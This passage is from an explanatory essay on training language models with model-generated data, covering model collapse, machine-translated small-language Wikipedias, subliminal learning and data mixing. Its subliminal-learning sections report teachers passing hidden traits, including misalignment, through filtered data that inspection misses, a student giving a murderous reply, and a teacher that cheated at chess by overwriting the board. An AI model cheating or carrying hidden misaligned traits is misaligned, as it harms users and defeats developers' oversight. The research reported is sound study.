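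After 100 rounds, about a quarter of the chains have a larger variance than they started with, and a few have a much larger one, so the average variance across chains doesn't fall. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the variance of each chain shrinks to zero in the long run. They call the loss of the tails "early collapse" and the stage when the distribution has become narrow and bears little resemblance to the original "late collapse".

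The example shows that collapse under replacement is certain eventually, but it can be slow. With a million values per round, 100 rounds would move the mean by only a hundredth of σ and reduce the variance by about 0.01%. Suresh and colleagues similarly conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are large, if models estimate frequencies about as well as the data allow. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies the new randomness in each round as the main cause and finds that generating more data in later rounds slows the decline. If every round drew twice as many values as the one before, the mean would never drift further than it does in two rounds of the original size, but the developer would have to generate and process ever larger datasets.

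### Experiments with text and images

Real models have deteriorated much faster than a bell curve with a large sample would. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

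They measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts a text, and a score of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens at every step. Fine-tuning on the real text had brought the score down from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on generated text alone, it rose again by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original text stayed in the data for each generation, there was only minor damage. (The models that kept some original text also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

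Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as one would expect if the tail was disappearing. But later models also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have generated, because errors had built up from one generation to the next. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about Revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about the world's largest populations of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The team suspected that repetition like this might be causing the decline, but the models got worse when it penalised repeated phrases.

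This is good evidence that language models can collapse, but the conditions made collapse more likely. The model was tiny, and the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. Beam search leaves out unusual wording by design, so part of the loss came from this method and would have been smaller with ordinary sampling. Even the worst run ended with a perplexity of around 62, far better than before fine-tuning.

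Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied that factor directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They trained image models from scratch in every generation, using one type of model to generate photographs of faces and another to generate handwritten digits. They scored quality (whether the images looked like real ones) separately from diversity (how much of the variety in real images the model could produce).

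When synthetic images replaced the real training data and were sampled at random, quality and diversity both fell clearly within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's faces grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. The team then set the models to favour typical images, a common setting because it makes pictures look better. Quality held up, but diversity fell even faster. The digits stayed legible, but the model ended up producing hardly more than one version of each, a loss that checking whether each image looks right would not reveal. Synthetic images on the web have probably gone through a similar selection, because people tend to publish the pictures they like best.

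When Alemohammad and colleagues also kept the original photographs in the training set, the decline slowed but did not stop over the handful of generations they tested, although the face model's set also retained synthetic images from earlier generations. Adding new real images in every generation halted the decline, and quality and diversity settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and synthetic images, not on the first model's quality. In simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the result, and harm began only above a threshold, which was lower when the models favoured typical outputs more strongly.

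Critics reply that developers can keep all earlier data alongside new model outputs, or check outputs before training on them. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examine the first approach in *Collapse or Thrive*, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) propose the second in *Beyond Model Collapse*.

### One synthetic example in a thousand

Developers spend heavily on larger datasets because of scaling laws, the observed patterns in which a model's error falls as its data and size grow. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argued that synthetic data could break these patterns. In its theory and in tests on an arithmetic task and text generated with Llama 2, extra data could stop helping, and models could even "un-learn" skills.

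In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found that if as little as one training example in a thousand is synthetic, larger and larger training sets may not improve performance. Their proof concerns supervised regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from an input. In the simplest case, the number is a weighted sum of d measurements plus random noise, and the model has to find the weights. The examples called synthetic have the same kinds of inputs as the real ones, but their answers follow weights slightly different from the true ones, as they would if an imperfect model had supplied them.

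The result follows from what the fitted model does with the mixture. Let p be the synthetic share of the data. With unlimited data, the fitted weights settle on a blend, of which p comes from the wrong weights and 1 − p from the right ones. The model's predictions are therefore off by p times the gap between the two rules. If c² is the average square of that gap, σ² the variance of the noise and n the number of examples, the error of a model with plenty of data is approximately

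σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Adding data reduces the first term but not the second, so any constant share of synthetic data keeps the error above some minimum. One in a thousand is only an example, and the preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* used 1%.

The error floor can be very low. If one example in a thousand is synthetic, p² is a millionth. Suppose there are 100 measurements per example and σ² and c² both equal 1. With 10,000 examples, the ordinary error is 0.01, which is ten thousand times the error due to synthetic data. The two errors become equal only at 100 million examples. "Collapse" here means that adding data eventually stops improving the model, whereas in the OPT-125m experiment it meant that the model's output degenerated into text about blue-tailed jackrabbits.

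The proof also assumes that the synthetic answers are wrong in a consistent direction, that their quality stays fixed as the dataset grows, and that training treats them exactly like real ones. It involves only one round of training, so there is no feedback loop. The team's experiments with language models and image networks agreed with the theory. In the team's simplified model of neural networks, larger networks could make the damage worse. Once a network is large enough to fit its training data exactly, making it even larger might reduce the damage but would not remove it.

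The result alone does not show that synthetic data are worse than human data, because the formula applies to wrong answers from any source. If one example in a thousand came from people who shared a consistent prejudice, the floor would be just as high. The case against synthetic data needs a further premise, such as that model errors are more uniform than human ones or harder for developers to remove.

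### How much human data a loop needs

Several papers from 2026 examine training sets that mix synthetic data with new human data in every generation, which is closer to what happens when developers crawl the web. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analyse the type of model behind most image generators. If a fraction α of each generation's data is new and real, an error made m generations ago still counts, but its weight has fallen to

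(1 − α)^(2m)

With 10% real data, each old error keeps 81% of its weight from one generation to the next. If every generation makes an error of the same size, the total levels off at about five times the error of a single generation, compared with about 1.3 times with 50% real data. These figures hold only up to constant factors, and only if each generation's own error is small. In simulations over 20 generations, the distribution stayed stable with 90% real data, spread out somewhat with 50% and dispersed badly with 10%. The models in these simulations drifted away from the real data by scattering, whereas the bell curve usually becomes narrower.

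A constant share of real data prevents errors from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier estimates of the necessary share were too optimistic because of how they measured distance between distributions. They used ordinary straight-line distance, which becomes misleading when there are many possible outcomes. For example, two models that choose evenly among their options, with no options in common, are 1.41 apart if each has one option but only 0.02 apart if each has 5,000. By that measure, a model could lose many rare words and still seem close to human text.

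Marchi and colleagues used a different measure, which keeps two such models equally far apart however many options there are. They then asked how much the ratio of human to synthetic data must grow for the remaining error to shrink in proportion as the number of outcomes rises. Doubling the number of outcomes meant doubling the ratio under the old measure, but multiplying it by more than 5.6 under the new one. They present this as a minimum, but their theorem proves only that this much human data is enough, not that less would fail. For a language model with tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, such growth would rule out nearly any use of synthetic text. The result is better read as a warning about the earlier guarantees than as a guide to how much human data to use.

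Measuring this loss is also a practical problem. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list signs that developers can monitor, including fewer distinct phrases, more probability on frequent words and worse performance on rare subjects. But a rare category can seem intact while its contents change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image models for six rounds on small pictures of clothing, with handbags as the rare category. In each round, they mixed new real pictures with the previous model's output, after randomly altering some of that output.

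After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of the share they should have had. The disturbance had turned typical bags into odd ones and changed pictures of other items just enough for the classifier to label them as bags. Counting only the labels would have missed this loss. The same could happen with text if a developer counted how many documents mention a small language or a minority group without checking what they say. The experiment is artificial, since the researchers added the disturbance themselves and, in their main experiments, used only 128 examples per round.

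### Wikipedias in small languages

The mathematics implies that collapse is slow where data are plentiful and fast where they are scarce. Outside a laboratory, it is therefore most likely to appear in languages with few speakers. Wikipedia was a tiny part of Olmo 3's pretraining data, but it is the largest source of online text in some of these languages.

MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) begins with Kenneth Wehr, a German who began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years earlier. His first act was to delete almost everything in it. According to Feedbagel's *AI and Machine Translation Create Error-Ridden Wikipedia Articles in Vulnerable Languages*, a summary that quotes the magazine's article, people who did not speak Greenlandic had published virtually every page. Over time, Wehr noticed that more and more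 pages seemed to be copied from machine translation and contained grammatical mistakes, meaningless words and false statements.

Other languages besides Greenlandic are also affected. Volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained passages produced this way.

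The article then describes a feedback loop. Translation systems and chatbots learn small languages from text on the web, including these pages. They learn the errors too and translate badly, and people who can't judge the results paste them into Wikipedia, where the next generation of models learns from them. Each step is plausible, since developers do train on Wikipedia and someone who doesn't speak Inuktitut can't correct a faulty sentence in it.

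Wehr's deletions and the large amount of machine translation are documented, although the percentages are estimates by volunteers and journalists. The harm to models, however, is an inference. To establish it, a researcher would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect pages and one without, and have fluent speakers compare their translations. Models for such languages also perform poorly because there is so little text, so it would be hard to tell whether bad pages or too few pages were the cause.

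This is also not a pure case of a model learning from its own output. A machine translation starts from an article in another language, often one that people wrote, so it brings in outside information even when its grammar is wrong. People also chose to publish text in languages they couldn't read. Wehr's first clear-out came before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have produced the pages he deleted then. The case fits the theory best in how little good text is available. Where a language has only a few hundred good pages, a few hundred bad ones can make up half of what a model learns from, and there may be no larger stock of human writing online to offset them.

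## The case that model-generated data do more harm: passing on hidden traits

Besides leaving out rare content, model-written text can pass on traits that a reader cannot see. A student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up the teacher's habits even when that output has nothing to do with them, such as lists of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. A developer could check every document in a synthetic dataset and still miss the problem.

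### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Researchers discovered the effect by accident. One of them, Anna Sztyber-Betley, recalls in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find* that the team was studying a chatbot that had become hostile after training on flawed code. When asked for random numbers, the chatbot often gave numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The team removed those numbers and trained another model on the rest, and that model showed signs of the same hostility.

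To study the effect with a harmless trait, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used favourite animals:

1. They took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave it a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. It told the model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This was the teacher.
2. They showed the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them.
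3. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same GPT-4.1 model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. This was the student.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not produce the preference by itself. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems.

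A reader who repeated the experiment found that the student also named the owl slightly more often, about 1% of the time, when asked for its least favourite animal, so part of the effect may be a general boost to the word "owl". But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student with a preference for cats never named them as its least favourite.

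In a more worrying experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, which they had fine-tuned on insecure code. They removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student's reply to a user who had had enough of her husband. The team also had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and kept only solutions with correct answers and harmless reasoning. Students trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. This experiment is the closest to normal practice, since developers often fine-tune reasoning models on other models' worked solutions, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.

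### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student begin as identical copies. The teacher takes one small training step on some task, such as naming owls. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any other material. If L measures a model's error on the teacher's task, then

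L(student) ≤ L(starting model)

So the student cannot get worse at the teacher's task and will normally get slightly better, even though it never trained on that task.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. Both start at 0. The model answers animal questions with the value of a, and number questions with a + b. Training on animal questions raises the teacher's a to 1, which also raises its answer to number questions to 1. The student trains only on the teacher's answers to number questions, which raises its a + b from 0 to 1. Because both parameters contribute equally to the sum, each rises to 0.5. The student's answer to animal questions is now 0.5, halfway to the teacher's.

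Now suppose a different student answers number questions with b − a. To match the teacher's answer of 1, training raises b to 0.5 and lowers a to −0.5, which moves the student's answer to animal questions away from the teacher's. The same data have the opposite effect because the parameters play different roles in this student. In a neural network, the starting values help determine each parameter's role, so a trait should pass most easily between models that started with the same parameter values.

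In the experiments, traits usually passed only between models with the same base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. The journal version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the condition for transfer as having the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

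The theorem is only a limited explanation of the language model results. It covers a single small training step in which a student learns the teacher's exact probabilities on unfiltered data, whereas the language models were trained for many steps on filtered text. It also allows the improvement to be zero. In the discussion below their online post, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues agree that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results.

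### How robust the effect is

The first experiments tested simple traits, and some failed. For example, Cloud and colleagues could not pass on "wealth seeking behavior". Sztyber-Betley calls subliminal learning "a weak effect" and says that not every paragraph of AI-generated text contains a hidden message. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that the original method clearly worked in only one of four models and failed for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans.

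Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, went further and argued that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training shortcut that leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. It was also sensitive to the system prompt. One student model named wolves 50% of the time when it had the same system prompt in training and testing, but only 13% when they left the prompt out of the test.

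Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, overturned the claim about LoRA. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible add-on named cats 87% of the time, while one that trained all its parameters did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also passed on the preference strongly. The proposed explanation is that a student with few parameters to adjust, or very many lists to fit, cannot simply memorise them. A general shift towards the teacher is then the easiest way to predict the numbers. If so, collecting more data from the same teacher makes the problem worse. (For each setting, the team chose the size of the training steps that passed on the preference most strongly, so 87% shows how large the effect can be, not what a developer should expect.)

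Other studies have examined where the signal is. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, suggested that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals, so that making "owl" more probable also makes the numbers entangled with it more probable. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persisted without the entangled numbers. They traced it to the few places in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers.

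A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, can push the model towards a certain behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal works much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns to add a similar one. Undoing this change removed more than half of the student's new preference. The finding helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, neither adding the vector directly nor training on the teacher's numbers affected the model's answers.

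Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that teachers can also pass on more complex traits. One teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although their training data contained neither names nor French.

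In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. With text alone, passing on the French habit took 50 times as many lists, and the habit peaked at 17%. Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a teacher that was good at counting letters could pass on this skill to an unrelated model, and found no transfer. They present their results as proof that hidden traits can be passed on, but say they have not established how much this matters in commercial training.

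### Social bias in harmless-looking text

Stories and code are closer than number lists to the synthetic data that developers use. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had deliberately biased teacher models write both, as well as solutions to mathematics problems. They removed every example that mentioned the targeted group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. They then tested these models with questions whose correct answer was "unknown". On a scale where 100 means a stereotyped answer every time, training on the stories raised the bias of three models by an average of 16 to 25 points at its peak. Code had a smaller effect, and mathematics had almost none, perhaps because a correct solution leaves little freedom in how to write it.

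The same experiments are also evidence against the general claim that synthetic data are harmful. When an ordinary teacher wrote the stories and code, training on them lowered the bias by 3 to 8 points. The harm occurred only when the researchers had made the teacher biased, and it was much weaker when the teacher and student came from different model families. For one model, stories from a teacher in another family slightly reduced bias.

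Human text may also have contributed. Common stereotypes carried over far more strongly than their opposites. In open-ended answers, a stereotype of poor people as lazy raised the share of biased responses by 62 percentage points, compared with 5 for a claim that they were diligent. Cho and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies associations already present from pretraining. However, another model judged which answers were biased, and it may simply have flagged "lazy" more readily than "diligent".

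### Why reading the data is not enough

Developers usually handle bad training data by finding and deleting them, but subliminal learning makes that much harder. Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and asked language models to look for the hidden trait, and neither method found it reliably. A detector that estimates whether a model wrote a text wouldn't help, because the developer already knows the data came from a model. Stereotypes in human writing can also get past filters, as prejudice against African American English does, but someone who knows what to look for can usually find them in the text.

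Statistical tests of a whole dataset are more promising. Cho and colleagues measured whether a biased instruction would have made the examples in a dataset more probable. Their test flagged 15 of 24 contaminated datasets and none of 12 clean ones, but it caught only one of the six datasets with a gender bias. It also requires the developer to guess the bias in advance and have a suitable model to run it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses the data to reconstruct an instruction reflecting the hidden trait. Developers can also examine the student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its parameters.

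Some traits that seem hidden can be detected in the data. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, teacher models with a preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests, and filters removed any answer that mentioned it. The preference still passed even to unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work showing that the filtered answers contained subtle clues, which people and language models could often spot. Better filtering might therefore stop some of this transfer, particularly between unrelated models.

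The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on the outputs of a closely related one, such as an earlier version built on the same base model. Ai2's filter for political content in the Chinese models' answers couldn't remove a subliminal signal, but Olmo 3 probably has considerable protection because its base model is different from theirs. A company that uses its own chatbot to generate data for the next version may lack that protection.

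### Whether human data have a counterpart

The theorem doesn't apply to human writing, since a person and a language model don't start from the same parameters. Human text can still teach a model more than its subject suggests. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on outdated bird names sometimes answered like someone from the period when those names were in use. But a careful reader could see the connection between those names and the period.

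A closer counterpart comes from choosing among existing examples. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers from ordinary preference data. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026) explain the method. A model calculates how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" would strengthen its preference for the chosen answer in each pair. The researchers keep the pairs with the largest increase, remove any that relate directly to the target behaviour, and train a student model on the rest. Each pair shifts the student only very slightly towards owls, but the effects of thousands of pairs add up.

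This method has made student models mention a particular animal, answer in another language after training only on English, and give misaligned responses. Unlike the number lists, the selected data sometimes affect models unrelated to the one used to select them. Feng and colleagues reproduced the animal result with several existing datasets, including one drawn from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people write and vote on answers.

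Human words can therefore carry a hidden signal, and a developer who read the Stack Exchange answers one at a time would probably miss it. But a model selected these answers for their connection with owls. In an unselected collection, pairs that point slightly towards owls would tend to cancel out those that point slightly away. People could create a similar bias through consistent tastes in what they write or upvote, but these experiments didn't test that.

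## The case that selection and mixing matter more than origin

Several of the experiments described so far don't fit well with either the case against human-generated data or the case against synthetic data. Model-written documents improved behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*, and OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's flattery on the weight it had given to users' ratings, not on the ratings themselves.

Researchers who hold the third position conclude that knowing whether a person or a model wrote a text does little to help developers predict whether it will do harm. They think harm depends more on which examples developers keep, how they check them and what they mix them with. The strongest version of their argument is that the worst outcomes in the literature require a specific mistake, such as deleting the original data or training on unchecked output, which developers have every reason to avoid.

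### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, sometimes more than one in the same paper. They fall into three groups:

- Three definitions concern a model's average error on real data. Collapse can mean a catastrophic rise in this error, any rise at all, or a rise that continues without limit over the generations.
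- Four concern what the model generates. Its variety may shrink towards zero, whole clusters of real cases may vanish or blur together, the tail may disappear, or the model may produce things that never occur in real data.
- One concerns scaling laws. Collapse here means that adding data no longer improves the model at the rate expected from real data.

A model can collapse by one definition and not by another. When a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to its own output, its variance shrinks and its tails vanish, while its distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders, which is a separate problem from the lost tails.

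Two teams disagreed about how to interpret a single figure. Alemohammad and colleagues had trained a model of faces on the original photographs together with synthetic images from earlier generations. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the error had risen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) wrote that the figure better supported the view that keeping earlier data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it", because the error had stopped rising. The doubling matters to someone who wants realistic faces, but someone forecasting the next 50 generations will care more about whether the error keeps rising, and a handful of generations is too few to tell.

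### Keeping the original data

The best-known demonstrations of collapse replaced earlier training data with model outputs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that the data already on the internet remains available after a model is trained. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. The group therefore studied accumulation, in which each model's outputs are added to all the earlier data, including the original set.

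The bell curve shows how much difference this makes. Suppose again that each round draws n values, but that every value stays in the training set. To keep the calculation short, hold the variance at σ² and let the model estimate only the mean:

1. Draw n real values. Their average misses the true mean by a random error with variance σ²/n.
2. Draw n more values from a bell curve centred on that average, and add them to the set. They have a random error of their own, but they make up only half of the data, so they move the estimate by half of that error.
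3. Continue in the same way. In round k, the new values make up 1/k of the data and move the estimate by 1/k of their error.

Variances add up through the squares of these fractions, so after t rounds the expected squared error of the mean is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < (π²/6) × σ²/n

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. With 100 values per round, the typical error therefore stays below about 0.13σ. The first batch of real values already has a typical error of 0.1σ, so even an endless feedback loop increases the error by less than a third. Under replacement, the mean drifts by about σ in the first 100 rounds and keeps drifting after that.

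Kazdan and colleagues derived a formula for the case where the model also re-estimates the variance. It implies that with 100 values per round, the variance settles on average at about 98% of its original value. For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error under replacement grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 times the error of the first model.

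Accumulation also means that a later model can still learn a rare word that an earlier one lost, because the original text stays in the training set. The word's frequency can still be badly wrong, though. By the same arithmetic as for the mean, a word that occurred once in the original text typically ends up with a frequency that is off by about 80% of its starting value.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data in each generation, the error rose over the generations, and one eighth-generation model produced the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. The models trained on accumulated data had more data in each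 generation, which could have explained the difference, so the team also tried replacement with equally large synthetic datasets. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. Keeping a good original collection in the training data protected the later models, regardless of who or what wrote it. This supports the third position better than an experiment with human text would have. But stories for young children contain few rare words or facts, so the experiment was a weak test of what happens to the tail of the distribution.

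### A fixed training budget

Accumulation has a practical drawback, since each model must process more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore added a regime in which all data remain available but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. They compared it with the other two:

| Regime | What each new model trains on | Error on real data over the generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Only the previous model's output | Usually keeps rising |
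| Accumulation | All real and synthetic data so far | Typically levels off |
| Accumulation with a fixed budget | A random sample of all data so far | Rises slowly, then typically levels off at a higher value |

The results were similar for bell curves, linear regression, one other simple statistical method, and language models in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A fixed budget causes some damage because the original data makes up a shrinking share of the sample. If every generation adds as much data as the original set contained, that share falls to about 1% after 100 generations. When Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence, nobody had proved that the error must level off under a fixed budget.

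Kazdan and colleagues also asked how much synthetic data to add when the original data are limited. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of original examples from an existing dataset and synthetic, model-generated examples. With up to 1,024 original examples, adding roughly another 1,024 synthetic ones reduced the error. With more than 1,024 original examples, adding synthetic ones almost always increased it. Original examples alone even produced lower error than mixed sets that contained ten times as many original examples.

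Removing the synthetic examples helped more than collecting many more original ones, which is a problem for the view that origin is unimportant. But Kazdan and colleagues had filtered out only the generated answers that were too long, without checking the quality of the rest. They describe their experiments as pessimistic because developers normally filter their data heavily.

### Checking as a source of new information

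A model that trains on its own unchecked answers learns nothing about which ones are wrong. An external checker can supply that information. Suppose a model solves mathematics problems correctly 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, the checker accepts 570 correct ones and 40 wrong ones. If the next model trains only on the accepted solutions, 93% of its training examples are correct, compared with 60% before checking.

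In general, if a share p of the generated examples is correct, and the checker accepts a share a of the correct examples and a share b of the wrong ones, the share of correct examples after checking is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a and b are equal, the result is p again and the check has no effect. All the improvement comes from the difference between them. That difference comes from running the code when a program does the checking, and from knowledge of the subject when a human expert does. In both cases, facts from outside the model enter the training set, even if the model wrote all the text.

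The checker need not be perfect. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) cites three studies, including *Beyond Model Collapse*, in which even a small amount of feedback about the truth greatly reduced the risk of collapse. Using another model as the checker is less reliable, because if both models learned the same error, the checker will accept it as readily as a correct answer.

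Verification also protects only against the faults it checks for. Cloud and colleagues kept only correct mathematics solutions from their misaligned teacher, and the students still became misaligned. Verification can also make rare content rarer. If a model solves 90% of 900 easy problems and 20% of 100 hard ones, a perfect checker keeps 810 easy solutions and 20 hard ones, so the hard problems fall from 10% of the data to 2.4%. A developer would have to notice this and generate more attempts at the hard problems.

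### Rephrased web pages and generated textbooks

The largest experiment on mixing compared two kinds of synthetic text for pretraining: rephrased web pages and newly written textbook chapters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens each. Their natural text came from Common Crawl. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced both kinds of synthetic text. It rewrote web pages, either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and wrote the textbook chapters around keywords from web pages.

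The team measured how well each model predicted 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles:

| Synthetic text | Used alone | One third, with two thirds web text | Two thirds, with one third web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages | No better than web text | Much better than web text | About as good as the one-third mixture |
| Generated textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens | Worse than web text |

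With larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedia-style text was about 30% across the sizes tested. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in small training runs towards 30% in larger ones. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

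One Mistral model wrote all of this text, so the fact that it is synthetic cannot explain the difference between the columns or the rows. A likely explanation is how much information came from outside the model. A rephrased page keeps most of what a person wrote, whereas the model writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords and supplies everything else. This also supports the case for human data, because the more successful method relied more on what people had written.

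A stronger model did not always produce better training data. In a separate test with Llama 3 models, text from the 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from the 3-billion-parameter model. But text from the 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from the 8-billion one, and its encyclopedia-style text was consistently worse. Choosing the right mixture may therefore help more than using the strongest available model.

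The results also conflict with a simple reading of *Strong Model Collapse*, in which any constant share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. Kang and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate the error that would remain with unlimited data and model size. The estimate was lower for every mixture than for web text alone. In the regression proof, only the synthetic examples followed a wrong rule, whereas in this experiment the raw web pages also differed from the test text, so training on them alone would still leave some error. Mixing can reduce that remaining error if the web and synthetic text differ from the test text in different ways.

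The size of the speed-up probably depends on the comparison, which was with unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page in clear English also cleans it, so developers who already filter their pages might gain less. Rephrasing had no overall benefit in the midtraining experiment with Steerling-8B, for instance. Kang and colleagues also note that they studied only one round of training and relied mainly on prediction error, without testing for social bias or safety.

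### How little new data can be enough

Theorists have tried to establish when a feedback loop stays stable over many generations. Barzilai and Shamir studied accumulation when the only real data is the original batch. They considered models fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. They proved that the model can stay close to the truth even as the original data's share of the training set shrinks towards zero. The number of examples per round must grow with the number of rounds, but only very slowly.

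The proof assumes that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, that any outcome possible under one parameter setting is possible under all, and that the data are informative enough to determine the parameters. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet such conditions, at least approximately. Without them, accumulation can fail quickly. Barzilai and Shamir constructed families of models in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though its training set still includes the original data. These examples are artificial, but they show that keeping the old data does not by itself prevent failure.

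In May 2026, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* claimed that "adding just one data point" stops models from producing gibberish. According to Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026), this works even with an infinite amount of machine-generated data. The result first appeared in a preprint, *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), and was later published in Physical Review Letters.

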